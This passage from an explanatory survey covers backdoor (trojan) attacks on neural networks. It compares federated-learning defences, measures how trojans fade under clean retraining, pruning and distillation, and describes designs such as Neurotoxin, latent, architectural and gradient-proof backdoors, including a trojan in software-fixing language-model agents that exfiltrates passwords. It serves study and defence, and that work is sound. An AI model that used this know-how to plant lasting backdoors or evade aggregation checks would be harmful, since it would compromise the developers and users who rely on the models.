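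Multi-Krum reduced the patient attack's success rate to 12.2%, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. With FLAME, the attack succeeded 84.2% of the time, more often than with no defence. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME flagged were malicious, so it mostly discarded honest ones, which would have increased the attacker's share of the average.

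Krum's good result also depends on the attacker not planning for it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained trojaned models to stay close to the current joint model, and Krum then selected one with high probability even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of 1,000 participants.

The patient attack did best with triggers the attacker computed from the joint model. One of these, IBA, reached 100% success against every method in the table and against Multi-Krum and FLAME. Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger could fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning, so part of this success came from the trigger acting as an adversarial example rather than from a trojan. That part exploits a weakness that honest training produces, which no way of combining updates can remove.

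Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a survey with new experiments, tested a weaker attacker on CIFAR-10. He controlled 4 of 100 participants and submitted updates of normal size:

| Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% | 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 20.6% | 86.5% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| Size limit with noise | 100% | 71.5% | 86.6% |

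FLAME did much better here than in BackFed. The attacker had fewer malicious participants and put the trigger on only 5 of every 64 training pictures, compared with 20 of 64 in BackFed. A published success rate for a defence therefore means little without the number of attackers and how heavily they poisoned their data. On two easier sets of greyscale pictures, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME all kept attack success below 3%.

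Lian and colleagues also tested whether attackers do better when each trains on a different piece of the trigger, as is often claimed. Earlier studies had compared several attackers holding pieces with one attacker holding the whole trigger, so they could not separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers. Adding attackers who all used the whole trigger raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and the gains were largest when the pieces were in the corners of the picture. For a defender, the number of participants an attacker controls matters more than how the attacker divides the trigger.

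The ranking was similar in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which had only four participants. Attack success was 94.9% with plain averaging, 49.8% with a median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. The median and trimmed mean gave identical results because, with four values, both average the middle two.

### Attacks that only lower accuracy

Many published tests of these defences use availability poisoning, which only lowers accuracy, instead of a trojan. According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers using simple methods of this kind submit random noise or reverse the direction of an honest update. More careful attackers measure how much honest updates vary and keep theirs within that range.

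*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* describes PoisonedFL, a 2025 attack that pushes the joint model in the same random direction every round. Earlier attacks often changed direction between rounds and so partly cancelled themselves out. The researchers simulated 1,200 honest participants and 240 fake ones, and tested the attack against several defenses. On CIFAR-10, the joint model's error rate was 89% to 90% with a size limit on updates, 88% to 90% with FLTrust and 81% to 87% with FLAME. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an error rate of 90%.

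These figures show that many small changes can add up despite a limit on each one, which also matters for trojans. They do not measure how well the defences stop a trojan, because a trojan attacker's updates must also preserve ordinary accuracy.

Defences can also rank differently against trojans than against attacks that lower accuracy. In the aircraft-engine study, Krum consistently rejected the trojan update, but its results against accuracy-lowering attacks varied widely from run to run.

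### Secure aggregation

All the defences in the table above require the server to examine or adjust individual updates. These updates can reveal private information about a participant's data, so some systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. For example, two participants could agree on a secret random number, which one adds to his update and the other subtracts from hers. Each submission then looks random, but the numbers cancel in the total.

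Secure aggregation also hides the attacker. If ten participants' changes to one weight add up to 20, the server cannot tell whether one submitted 20 and the rest 0, or all ten submitted 2. Without the individual updates, it cannot take their median, compare them with Krum or group them with FLAME. The developer can ask participants to limit the size of their updates, but the server can verify this only if the protocol includes a check. Even if the developer later finds a trojan, he cannot trace it to the participant who submitted it.

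Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that the server could not detect unusual updates unless the cryptographic protocol tested for them. In 2018, they considered doing this securely and efficiently a difficult open problem.

The server can still test the joint model or limit how far it moves in each round. Lian and colleagues note that such defences are less vulnerable to attackers who coordinate their updates, but reduce ordinary accuracy or need trusted resources such as clean data. For example, in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, when size limits and noise added to the average were strong enough to stop the trojan, they also greatly reduced the word predictor's accuracy. With milder settings, the attack remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round.

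### One supplier sending one file

If an attacker supplies a complete update file, his changes are not averaged with anyone else's. To raise a weight by 0.2, he writes a change of 0.2 into the file, and the device applies all of it. He has no reason to enlarge the update, so a size limit designed to catch model replacement might not affect him. The developer also has no other updates from the same round to compare the file with, so the median, Krum and clustering cannot be used. Krum's 5.1% in BackFed therefore does not measure how easily a developer could find a trojan in a single supplier's file.

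In federated learning, the attacker has less control over the result, because honest participants contribute to the same round and keep training the model afterwards. Some attacks, such as Neurotoxin, are designed to make the trojan last after the attacker leaves. But the attacker can try again whenever the server picks him, and he does not need to break into the developer's systems or forge a signature. A compromised phone is still a genuine participant, so checking its identity would not expose the attack. The developer then signs the trojaned model, as with the contractor's poisoned pictures.

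## How long does a trojan last when the model is retrained on clean data?

Later honest training tends to weaken a trojan in a federated model, and it can do the same in a model trained by a single developer. Suppose version 8 of the traffic-sign classifier contains a trojan, and the developer produces versions 9, 10 and 11 by fine-tuning on clean pictures. Each round changes the weights, so the trojan may disappear without the developer knowing it was there. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, a team at the University of Chicago measured how many updates this takes.

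### One poisoned round and 15 updates

The Chicago team studied *one-shot poisoning*, in which the attacker can poison the training data only once, either for the first training run or for the first update. All later data are clean. The attacker doesn't know the network's weights and can't control training.

The team's measure, *survivability*, is the number of later clean updates through which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, set at 50%. If the rate is 96%, 81%, 58% and 43% after four successive updates, the survivability is 3. If the developer releases an update every three months, that trojan would work in released models for about a year. A survivability of 0 means that the first clean update brought the rate down to 50% or less, but a weaker trojan may remain.

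The images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. The team trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-9, on half of each training set and used the other half for updates. To imitate distribution drift, they rotated the digits by another 4 degrees before each update and shifted the hue of the CIFAR-10 images by another 0.02, about 7 degrees on the colour wheel. After 15 steps, the accuracy of a network that received no updates had fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10.

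Each update was five epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.01. The team ran 15 updates on each of five initial networks and averaged the results. They followed every trojan for 14 clean updates, so 14 is the highest possible survivability. The triggers were a BadNets patch, a blended pattern and WaNet's warping. The poison ratio was usually 10%.

All three trojans gradually weakened on both data sets, while clean accuracy stayed level. Two larger networks showed the same trends. The drift was artificial, though, and real changes in weather, cameras or road signs may affect a trojan differently.

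### The convergence theorem

The team also proved that clean fine-tuning removes a trojan under certain conditions, mainly that the loss functions are *strongly convex*. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

Let θ_clean be the weights at the lowest point of L_clean, and θ_mix the weights at the lowest point of the mixed loss with poison ratio a. The distance between them satisfies:

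‖θ_mix − θ_clean‖ ≤ a‖∇L_poison(θ_clean)‖ / (aσ_p + (1 − a)σ_c)

Here σ_p and σ_c are the minimum curvatures of L_poison and L_clean. For example, suppose a model has one weight, L_clean is lowest at 0, L_poison is lowest at 1, and both have the same constant curvature. The mixed loss is then lowest at a, so 10% poison moves the weight to 0.1 and 20% moves it to 0.2.

Clean fine-tuning starts at θ_mix and heads back to θ_clean, because the bowl has no other low point where it could stop. The theorem uses a learning rate of 1/(σ_c t) at step t, which starts high and then falls. The weights come within a distance ε of θ_clean in this number of steps:

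aγ_p / (ε(aσ_p + (1 − a)σ_c))

The constant γ_p limits how quickly the gradient of L_poison can change. If the two curvatures are equal, the number of steps is proportional to a, so doubling the poison ratio doubles the number of steps.

A neural network's loss has many low points, and the network can be at one of them with a trojan in place, since the trojan barely affects its output on clean pictures. The theorem assumes a single low point and no drift, and it measures the distance between weights instead of the attack success rate. It gives a reason to expect the trojan to fade, but the experiments are better evidence of how fast that happens.

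### Poison ratio, visibility and drift

The Chicago team varied one condition at a time, with these results:

| Change | Effect on survivability |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the first training run instead of an update | Usually longer |
| Raising the poison ratio | Longer at first, then shorter, and finally zero |
| Making the trigger more visible | Longer |
| Increasing the drift between updates | Shorter |
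| Training for 20 epochs per update instead of 5 | Slightly shorter in most cases |
| Poisoning two or five updates instead of one | Usually longer |

A trojan inserted through an update therefore usually doesn't last as long as one inserted during the first training run. The team suggests that the first run spreads the trojan more widely through the network. That run is also much longer, with 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 compared with five for an update. WaNet, the least visible trigger, had the lowest survivability, so an attacker who wants a lasting trojan has to accept a more visible trigger.

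The theorem suggests that a higher poison ratio means more steps to return to the clean weights, but beyond some ratio the trojans disappeared sooner. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives a number of steps that is enough. But the formula doesn't predict that survivability would fall to zero.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, reports the same pattern. As the poison ratio increased from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on a small clean set first rose and then fell sharply. The suggested explanation is that a heavily poisoned network fits clean pictures less well, so clean training has more errors to correct and changes the weights more. In one clean-label attack, the network correctly classified 99% of the fine-tuning pictures before fine-tuning when the poison ratio was 5%, but only 92% when it was 10%.

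That attack may be a special case. A clean-label attacker alters only pictures of the target class, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. At a 10% poisoning ratio, all of them carry the trigger, so the poisoned training set has no examples of the target class without it. This alone could explain many of the errors, and the problem would not arise with an attacker who uses false labels.

### A learning rate that rises and falls

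The learning rate had a much larger effect than the number of epochs. When the Chicago team raised it from 0.005 to 0.5, survivability fell to zero for all three triggers. But developers would not accept the resulting loss of accuracy. After 15 updates, clean accuracy was 91% on the digits instead of 99%, and 60% on CIFAR-10 instead of 92%.

The team then tried *slanted triangular learning rates*, a schedule that Howard and Ruder had introduced for text classifiers. The rate rises linearly from 0 to a maximum, here 0.5, and then falls linearly back to 0. The high rates move the weights far from their starting values, and the low rates at the end let the network settle at a new low point in the loss. Survivability was again zero in most cases, and it was also zero when the attacker had poisoned two or five updates. Clean accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR-10,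 so the schedule lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and had no measurable effect on the digits.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, using a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on a clean copy of the original training data. With a blended trigger, the attack success rate was still 97.8% after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Their schedule, with a maximum learning rate of 0.1, lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 8.1% and kept clean accuracy at about 94%.

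The schedule needs enough clean data. With 20% of the training set, it reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 4.4%, but with 10% the success rate stayed at 95.4%. Sha and colleagues could still remove the trojan with the smaller set by raising the maximum learning rate to 0.3, but clean accuracy fell by almost four points.

### A weight that clean pictures never use

The worked example with the yellow sticker helps to explain why the learning rate matters so much. There, a weight v = 10 connected a sticker-detecting unit to the "speed limit" logit. Let s be the unit's output and p the probability the network gives to "speed limit". For a picture of any other class, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is:

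∂L/∂v = p·s

On any clean picture, including one of a speed-limit sign, s is 0, so the gradient is 0 too. Even if the developer fine-tuned on millions of clean pictures, their gradients would never change v.

Only *weight decay* would change it. Many training programs use this to keep weights small, by shrinking every weight slightly at each step:

v_new = v_old(1 − ηλ)

The Chicago team set the decay λ to 0.0005. At a learning rate η of 0.01, each step multiplies v by 0.999995. The half-life, the number of steps it takes to halve v, is:

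ln 2 / (ηλ) = 0.693 / 0.000005 ≈ 139,000 steps

At a learning rate of 0.5, the half-life is about 2,800 steps. The old version gave a stop sign a probability of 95.5% for "stop" and 0.5% for "speed limit", a gap of ln(0.955/0.005) = 5.25 between the two logits. The sticker changes the answer as long as v is above 5.25, so the attack success rate would stay at 100% for about nine tenths of the half-life and then drop to 0%.

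An update in the CIFAR-10 experiments took about 245 steps, assuming it used all 25,000 available pictures in batches of 512. The team also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and makes a constant push about ten times as effective. This shortens the half-lives to about 13,900 and 280 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the trojan in the example would still last about 53 updates. Many of the team's real trojans fell below 50% within 14 updates, so weight decay cannot be the main reason they faded.

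### Features that the trojan shares

A real trigger detector rarely outputs zero on clean pictures, because ordinary signs also have yellow patches and square edges. Suppose the unit outputs 0.3 on every clean picture. With v = 10, this adds 3 to the "speed limit" logit and raises the "speed limit" probability on pictures of other signs from 0.5% to about 9%. The gradient on v is then 0.092 × 0.3 ≈ 0.028, more than five times the weight-decay term, which is 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005.

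Once the attacker's pictures are gone from the training set, nothing counteracts the updates from the clean pictures. If the rest of the network stayed the same, v would reach 5.25 after about 13 updates instead of 53. In practice, clean training also changes the filters that feed the unit, especially when the network has to learn new features because of drift, so the unit's response to the sticker may weaken too.

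More generally, one clean training step changes the loss on triggered pictures by approximately:

−η ∇L_poison · ∇L_clean

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the loss on triggered pictures rises and the trojan weakens. If they affect different weights, clean training leaves the trojan unchanged. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens the trojan. *BadCLIP++* (2026) analyses the angle between these gradients in a model that matches pictures with text, and uses the analysis to design a longer-lasting trojan.

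In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, compared trojans with and without neurons of their own. Like Gu and colleagues, they found neurons in ordinary trojaned networks that only the trigger activated. They then built trojans that had to share neurons with the main task, and fine-tuned both kinds on clean data. The attack success rates before and after were:

| Task | Separate neurons | Shared neurons |
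|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |
| Speech | 77.0% → 43.5% | 78.0% → 52.0% |
| Faces | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |

Overlap probably explains an important part of how long a trojan lasts, but not all of it. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation well, although that test counted any wrong label as a success. However, the speech trojan did not fade faster when it shared neurons, and the face trojan disappeared completely even though its neurons had seemed inactive on clean pictures. The one-weight example cannot explain the face result.

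### Why fine-tuning often failed in earlier tests

Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning alone is not a reliable defence, and others have since repeated this conclusion. *BAN* (2024) gives the same reason, that clean data do not activate the trojan. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that the channels used by conventional trojans contribute very little on clean pictures. Three important differences between the tests help explain why the Chicago results seem to contradict these findings.

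One factor is the learning rate. Developers usually fine-tune at a low rate to protect accuracy, and Sha and colleagues' trojans survived 100 epochs under those conditions. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) cites measurements in which ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights, perhaps because the network could not leave the loss minimum where it started. This would also explain why 20 epochs per update did little more than five.

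The data also differed. Most of the earlier tests fine-tuned the network once, on pictures like those it already classified well, which leaves little loss to reduce. The Chicago team fine-tuned up to 15 times on pictures that kept changing. Sha and colleagues similarly found that ordinary fine-tuning on the original task often failed to remove the trojan, but adapting a trojaned network from CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes, to CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate of a BadNets trigger from 94.5% to 22.1%.

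Whether a trojan survives also depends on the poison ratio, the share of training pictures that the attacker poisoned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks that had been trojaned with BadNets or one of two fainter triggers. Fine-tuning worked at poison ratios of 10% and 20%, but generally failed at 5% and below. At 1%, it lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 99.83% for BadNets, and from 98.12% to 82.36% for a blended trigger. This is a problem for developers who rely on fine-tuning, because an attacker who poisons few pictures is also harder to catch.

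Min and colleagues explain this by looking at the values just before the last layer. At a 10% ratio, triggered pictures formed a group well apart from clean pictures of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together, and this overlap seems to protect the trojan. In the sticker example, overlap weakened the trojan because clean pictures of *other* classes partly activated it, so training on them counteracted it. If triggered pictures instead resemble clean pictures of the *target* class, training the network to recognise that class may keep the trojan working.

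### Later tests on other models

The closest replication comes from continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another. Researchers have long known that learning a new task can erase an old one, which they call catastrophic forgetting. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats trojan removal as a case of such forgetting.

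In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks and put a trojan into the first. Three existing kinds of trojan, including BadNets, stopped working after two or three more tasks. Heat maps showed that the parts of the picture with the most influence on the network shifted from the trigger to features such as a dog's face. Each new task changes the network more than a small drift in hue would, so ordinary updates might take longer to disable a trojan.

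Guo and colleagues also found that forgetting was uneven. They compared 200 neurons important for the first task with 200 chosen at random. Over the later tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. They used this difference to design trojans that persist by relying on the stable neurons.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that backdoors in a federated model trained on CIFAR-10 gradually weakened after the malicious participants left at round 400. This happened with both BadNets and Neurotoxin, even though Neurotoxin is designed to make backdoors last longer.

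Trojans in some large models have survived retraining better. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tests a robot-control model with a poison ratio of 1%. The trojan's success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 clean fine-tuning steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the trojan's decline probably reflects a general loss of performance. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that further training on clean text did not remove a trojan from Pythia, an openly available model. Both results fit the pattern that trojans fade only weakly under gentle retraining, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

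### Fading as a defence

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this fading as a defence. In the proposed scheme, a model's owner randomly picks one outside trainer for each training step, and some of the trainers are malicious. The owner also checks about 10% of the steps. An attacker therefore seldom gets enough turns in a row to insert a trojan, and honest steps weaken any that he does insert. The paper measures survival in steps instead of updates, using the *absorption lifespan*, which is the number of honest steps after the attack during which the success rate stays at or above a threshold.

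The scheme depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end, since otherwise he could poison the last few steps. A developer who releases every update doesn't have this protection, because the poisoned version goes straight to the cars, where fading only limits how long the trojan works.

A trojan that has been mostly removed may take less training to restore than to insert for the first time. Sha and colleagues reduced the success rate of a BadNets trojan on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3%, then brought it back to 93.5% with two epochs of training on poisoned data. A network that had never contained the trojan needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. These results cast doubt on Seddik and colleagues' further assumption that the attacker has to start again once the success rate falls below the threshold.

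## Which trojans survive retraining, compression and copying?

A trojan fades when later training changes the weights it depends on, so whether it survives depends on where it sits in the model and what the developer does next. Some trojans depend on weights that legitimate training rarely changes. Others sit in layers that the developer keeps fixed, or in the model's computation graph. Many developers shrink a model before releasing it, by removing weights, storing them less precisely or training a smaller copy, and each of these steps may or may not remove a trojan.

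### Weights that honest training rarely changes

In the sticker example, training on clean pictures never changed the weights those pictures did not use. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning*, found that training changes only a small part of a network, so they suggested deliberately putting trojans in the weights it leaves unchanged.

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further for federated learning. Most of the size of a typical honest update comes from a small number of weights. The attacker identifies these weights from the latest change to the joint model and puts the trojan in others. Honest participants are then less likely to overwrite it after the attacker leaves.

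Zhang and colleagues measured a trojan's *lifespan*, the number of later rounds its success rate stays above 50%. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants and ten picked per round, an ordinary attack had a lifespan of 116 rounds. Neurotoxin reached 279 rounds in one test and 405 in another. On CIFAR-100, the lifespans were 943 and 1,723 rounds. With 100 classes, each honest participant has fewer pictures of the class the trojan affects, so honest training corrects it less often.

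For these trojans, the attacker taught the model to give pictures of one class the label of another, without adding a trigger to the pictures. Honest training works against this whenever it includes that class. A more typical trojan, which made the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, also lasted about twice as long with Neurotoxin. The CIFAR-10 model was still far from fully trained, with a clean accuracy of 67.5% when the attack began and 77% to 78% when the trojans fell below the threshold. A model near the end of training changes less, so both kinds of trojan might last longer there.

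Two further results support the explanation. Weak random noise added to a word predictor shortened the ordinary trojan's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin's trojan lost more rounds because noise moves every weight, including those that honest training leaves alone, where the trojan is hidden. The attacker can also avoid only a limited number of weights. In another test on the word predictor, avoiding 45% of the weights cut the lifespan from 78 rounds to 1, presumably because the rest could not hold the trojan well.

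Neurotoxin delays the fading but does not stop it, as the federated CIFAR-10 study described earlier showed.

Guo and colleagues found that in continual learning, the most stable neurons are those that matter most for the first task. Many continual-learning methods deliberately protect what the network has already learned, so its important weights may be the safest place for a trojan. This may explain the apparent conflict with Neurotoxin, where the attacker avoids the weights that matter most to honest training.

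Guo and colleagues designed two attacks and report that both stayed effective under several continual-learning methods. In the *Latent Task Backdoor*, the attacker poisons a single task and ties the trojan to the network's most stable parts. In the *Blind Task Backdoor*, the attacker slightly alters how the training program computes the loss across tasks. Only the first attack tests whether a trojan survives after the attacker has gone, because the second keeps interfering with later training.

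### Ordinary retraining of language-model agents

The previous section gave a formula, −η∇L_poison · ∇L_clean, for how one clean training step changes the loss on triggered inputs. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language models that fix software. A comment in the source code made the model try to send a file of passwords to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues then retrained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks.

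Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in attack success. In models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, it cut the success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the comment placed as early as possible, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so that rise could be due to chance.

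Zhan and colleagues varied the trojan's strength, measured by how low the loss on triggered inputs was before fine-tuning, and its gradient agreement, meaning whether the clean gradient pointed in a direction that also lowered that loss. With agreement held roughly constant, the weakest versions kept 23% attack success and the strongest up to 95%. Stronger trojans have further to fall before they fail, as in the sticker example, where a trojan with v = 20 is much further from 5.25 than one with v = 10. Survival also generally rose with gradient agreement, though not steadily.

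An attacker can increase both by training the trojaned model further before release, which raised survival after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-weight model. But the initial insertion was easy to notice in the largest model because it cut the share of benchmark tasks solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. The formula also describes only one small step, so it cannot predict the effect of thousands of updates, during which both gradients keep changing.

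### Layers that the developer keeps fixed

Retraining only the last layers of a network doesn't change a trojan in the earlier ones. BadNets partly showed this with Swedish traffic signs, where part of the trojan survived. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed the *latent backdoor* attack for this situation.

The attacker publishes a general model, the *teacher*, and expects others to adapt it into *student* models. The target class does not have to exist in the teacher. Write F_K(x) for the output of layer K, the last layer that carries the trojan. The attacker adjusts the weights up to that layer so that any triggered picture gives nearly the same output as a clean picture x_t of the target class:

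F_K(T(x)) ≈ F_K(x_t)

The developer then copies these layers, keeps them fixed and trains the rest on clean pictures. The trainable layers receive almost the same numbers for a triggered picture as for a real picture of the target class. When they learn to recognise the target class, they therefore also learn to give its label to triggered pictures, so clean training completes the trojan instead of weakening it.

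Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks:

| Student's task | Layers kept fixed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with an honest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| American traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The face model lost more than five points of clean accuracy. Yao and colleagues call this comparable, but a developer who had a trojan-free teacher for comparison might notice the drop. In the other three tasks, students trained from the trojaned teacher did slightly better than those trained from the trojan-free one.

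The teacher model for traffic signs was trained only on German signs. A trojan built from the researchers' own phone photographs of American stop signs still worked every time in the student model for American signs. When the trojan was built from a single photograph, the average success rate was 67.1%. Randomly chosen trigger patterns worked less than 20% of the time, so the trigger had to be computed from the network, and a plain yellow sticker would be a poor choice.

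This attack depends on the developer following the expected procedure. In the face model, the trojan was in the 14th layer, and retraining any layer before it reduced attack success to 0%. Clean accuracy also fell, because the student's data set was too small to train so many layers. A traffic-sign developer with plenty of recent pictures could more easily retrain that many layers without losing accuracy. But ordinary fine-tuning rarely reduces attack success to 0%, so other trojans may survive it.

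### Trojans in the graph

Retraining changes weights but does not normally remove operations from the graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares trojans in the weights with trojans in the graph. The attacker put BadNets, handcrafted and graph-based trojans into copies of VGG-11, a convolutional network, and trained them on CIFAR-10. All three worked more than 90% of the time. The developer then replaced every weight with a random value and trained the networks on photographs of faces.

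The BadNets and handcrafted trojans disappeared, as expected, because none of the weights that held them remained. The graph-based trojan still worked. With the trigger present, accuracy fell to about an eighth of its normal level, no better than guessing, and the network labelled every face as Will Smith. The attacker could rely on the trojan to cause errors after retraining but presumably could not choose the label, since the original CIFAR-10 network had no classes for people. The retrained network was also somewhat less accurate on clean pictures.

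The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same contrast in other CIFAR-10 studies, including studies of trojans hidden inside individual operations. It also notes that no widely used benchmark identifies the malicious parts of such graphs, so it is hard to measure how completely a repair has removed them.

*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a trojan built into the architecture of ResNet-18. An added connection carries a copy of the original picture past all the convolutional layers. A fixed function on this path checks for a pattern in the exact pixel values and, if it finds one, adds a large number to the input of the last layer. The function has no learned weights, so training cannot change it. The trigger alters each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. Camera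 noise would probably destroy such a pattern, so the trojan suits an attacker who can submit digital files.

These trojans survive only if the developer keeps the graph from the received file. They remain if he loads the whole file and continues training, but disappear if he builds the network from his own code and loads only the weights from the file.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

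*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a network can resist fine-tuning completely. Any network N that outputs 0 or 1 can be converted into a network N′ that gives the same output for every input. N′ is about three times as large and has one extra layer. For every loss computed from its outputs, the gradient with respect to every weight in N′ is zero, so gradient descent cannot change the weights. If N contains a trojan, N′ contains it too, and gradient descent cannot remove it.

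The construction places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output y₁, y₂ and y₃, the final unit outputs 1 when:

y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≥ 3/2

Suppose all three copies output 1, so the sum is 3. Changing one weight in the first copy can at most turn its output into 0. The sum is then 2, still above 1.5, so the final output stays at 1. If all three copies output 0, changing one weight can raise the sum only to 1, and the final output stays at 0. Small changes to the final unit's own weights don't change the output either, because the copies still agree and their sum is still 0 or 3.

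No single weight can therefore change the output, which makes every entry of the gradient zero. The training step becomes:

θ_new = θ_old − η · 0 = θ_old

Further steps start from the same weights, so they also change nothing. The proof does not cover weight decay, which would still shrink the weights.

This protection is hard to use in practice. The network can't learn, so a developer who fine-tuned it to correct for drift would find that neither the loss nor the weights had changed. Anyone who looked at the graph would also see three identical copies. The construction also relies on units that jump between 0 and 1, whereas real classifiers compute continuous class scores so that gradient descent can train them. If the final layer averaged three sets of continuous scores, each weight would affect the result and the gradient would no longer be zero.

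Goldwasser and colleagues also describe how a trojan can persist while the rest of the network learns normally. Some of their trojans, which they designed to escape detection by testing, activate only when the input contains a valid digital signature. On any other input, the part of the network that checks the signature outputs zero and, with a suitable final function, the weights in that part receive no gradient. This works like the sticker example, except that clean pictures never activate the detector, even partly. The argument for this version is informal, and an attacker could hardly put a digital signature on a street sign in a form that survives being photographed.

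### Pruning and distillation

Before release, a developer may make the network smaller by *pruning*, which removes weights, filters or neurons that seem unimportant. The developer may instead use *distillation*, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher). The student has its own weights, so it can pick up a trojan only through the teacher's outputs.

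*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, a paper of October 2026, includes tests of both on four ordinary trojans in ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. The fine-tuning and pruning used 1% of the data. In the distillation test, a smaller ResNet-18 learned from the teacher's outputs on clean pictures. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports these attack success rates:

| Trigger | Original network | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Distillation |
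|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 97.7% | 92.3% | 48.5% | 0.8% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Blended pattern | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.1% |

Pruning before fine-tuning made a clear difference to attack success only for the reflection trigger. Fine-tuning alone removed the patch and warping trojans, and the blended trojan survived fine-tuning with or without pruning. In the network with the patch trojan, however, fine-tuning alone reduced clean accuracy from 76.5% to 52.5%, compared with 70.2% when pruning came first.

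The effect of pruning also depends on how the developer chooses what to remove. Pruning inactive units would delete the sticker-detecting unit, which outputs 0 on clean pictures, but pruning the smallest weights would keep its connection to the "speed limit" score, which has a weight of 10. A trojan that shares neurons with the main task is harder to remove with either method. When Yao and colleagues pruned their face model, attack success began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons, and the model was almost useless by the time the trojan was gone.

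Distillation removed all four trojans. With 1,000 classes, a network without a trojan would choose the target label about 0.1% of the time by chance, and three of the four students were at that level. The students' clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of that of a student whose teacher had no trojan. Distillation probably removed the trojans because clean pictures never activate them, so the teacher's outputs on those pictures contain almost no information about them.

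This protection fails if the student's training pictures do activate the trojan. An attacker who controls the teacher's training can make this happen by tying the trojan to a feature already common in clean pictures. Such trojans succeeded in the students 94.8% to 99.0% of the time, though the lowest rate is slightly under the "above 96%" stated in the paper's abstract. They lowered the ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy on clean pictures by two to four percentage points.

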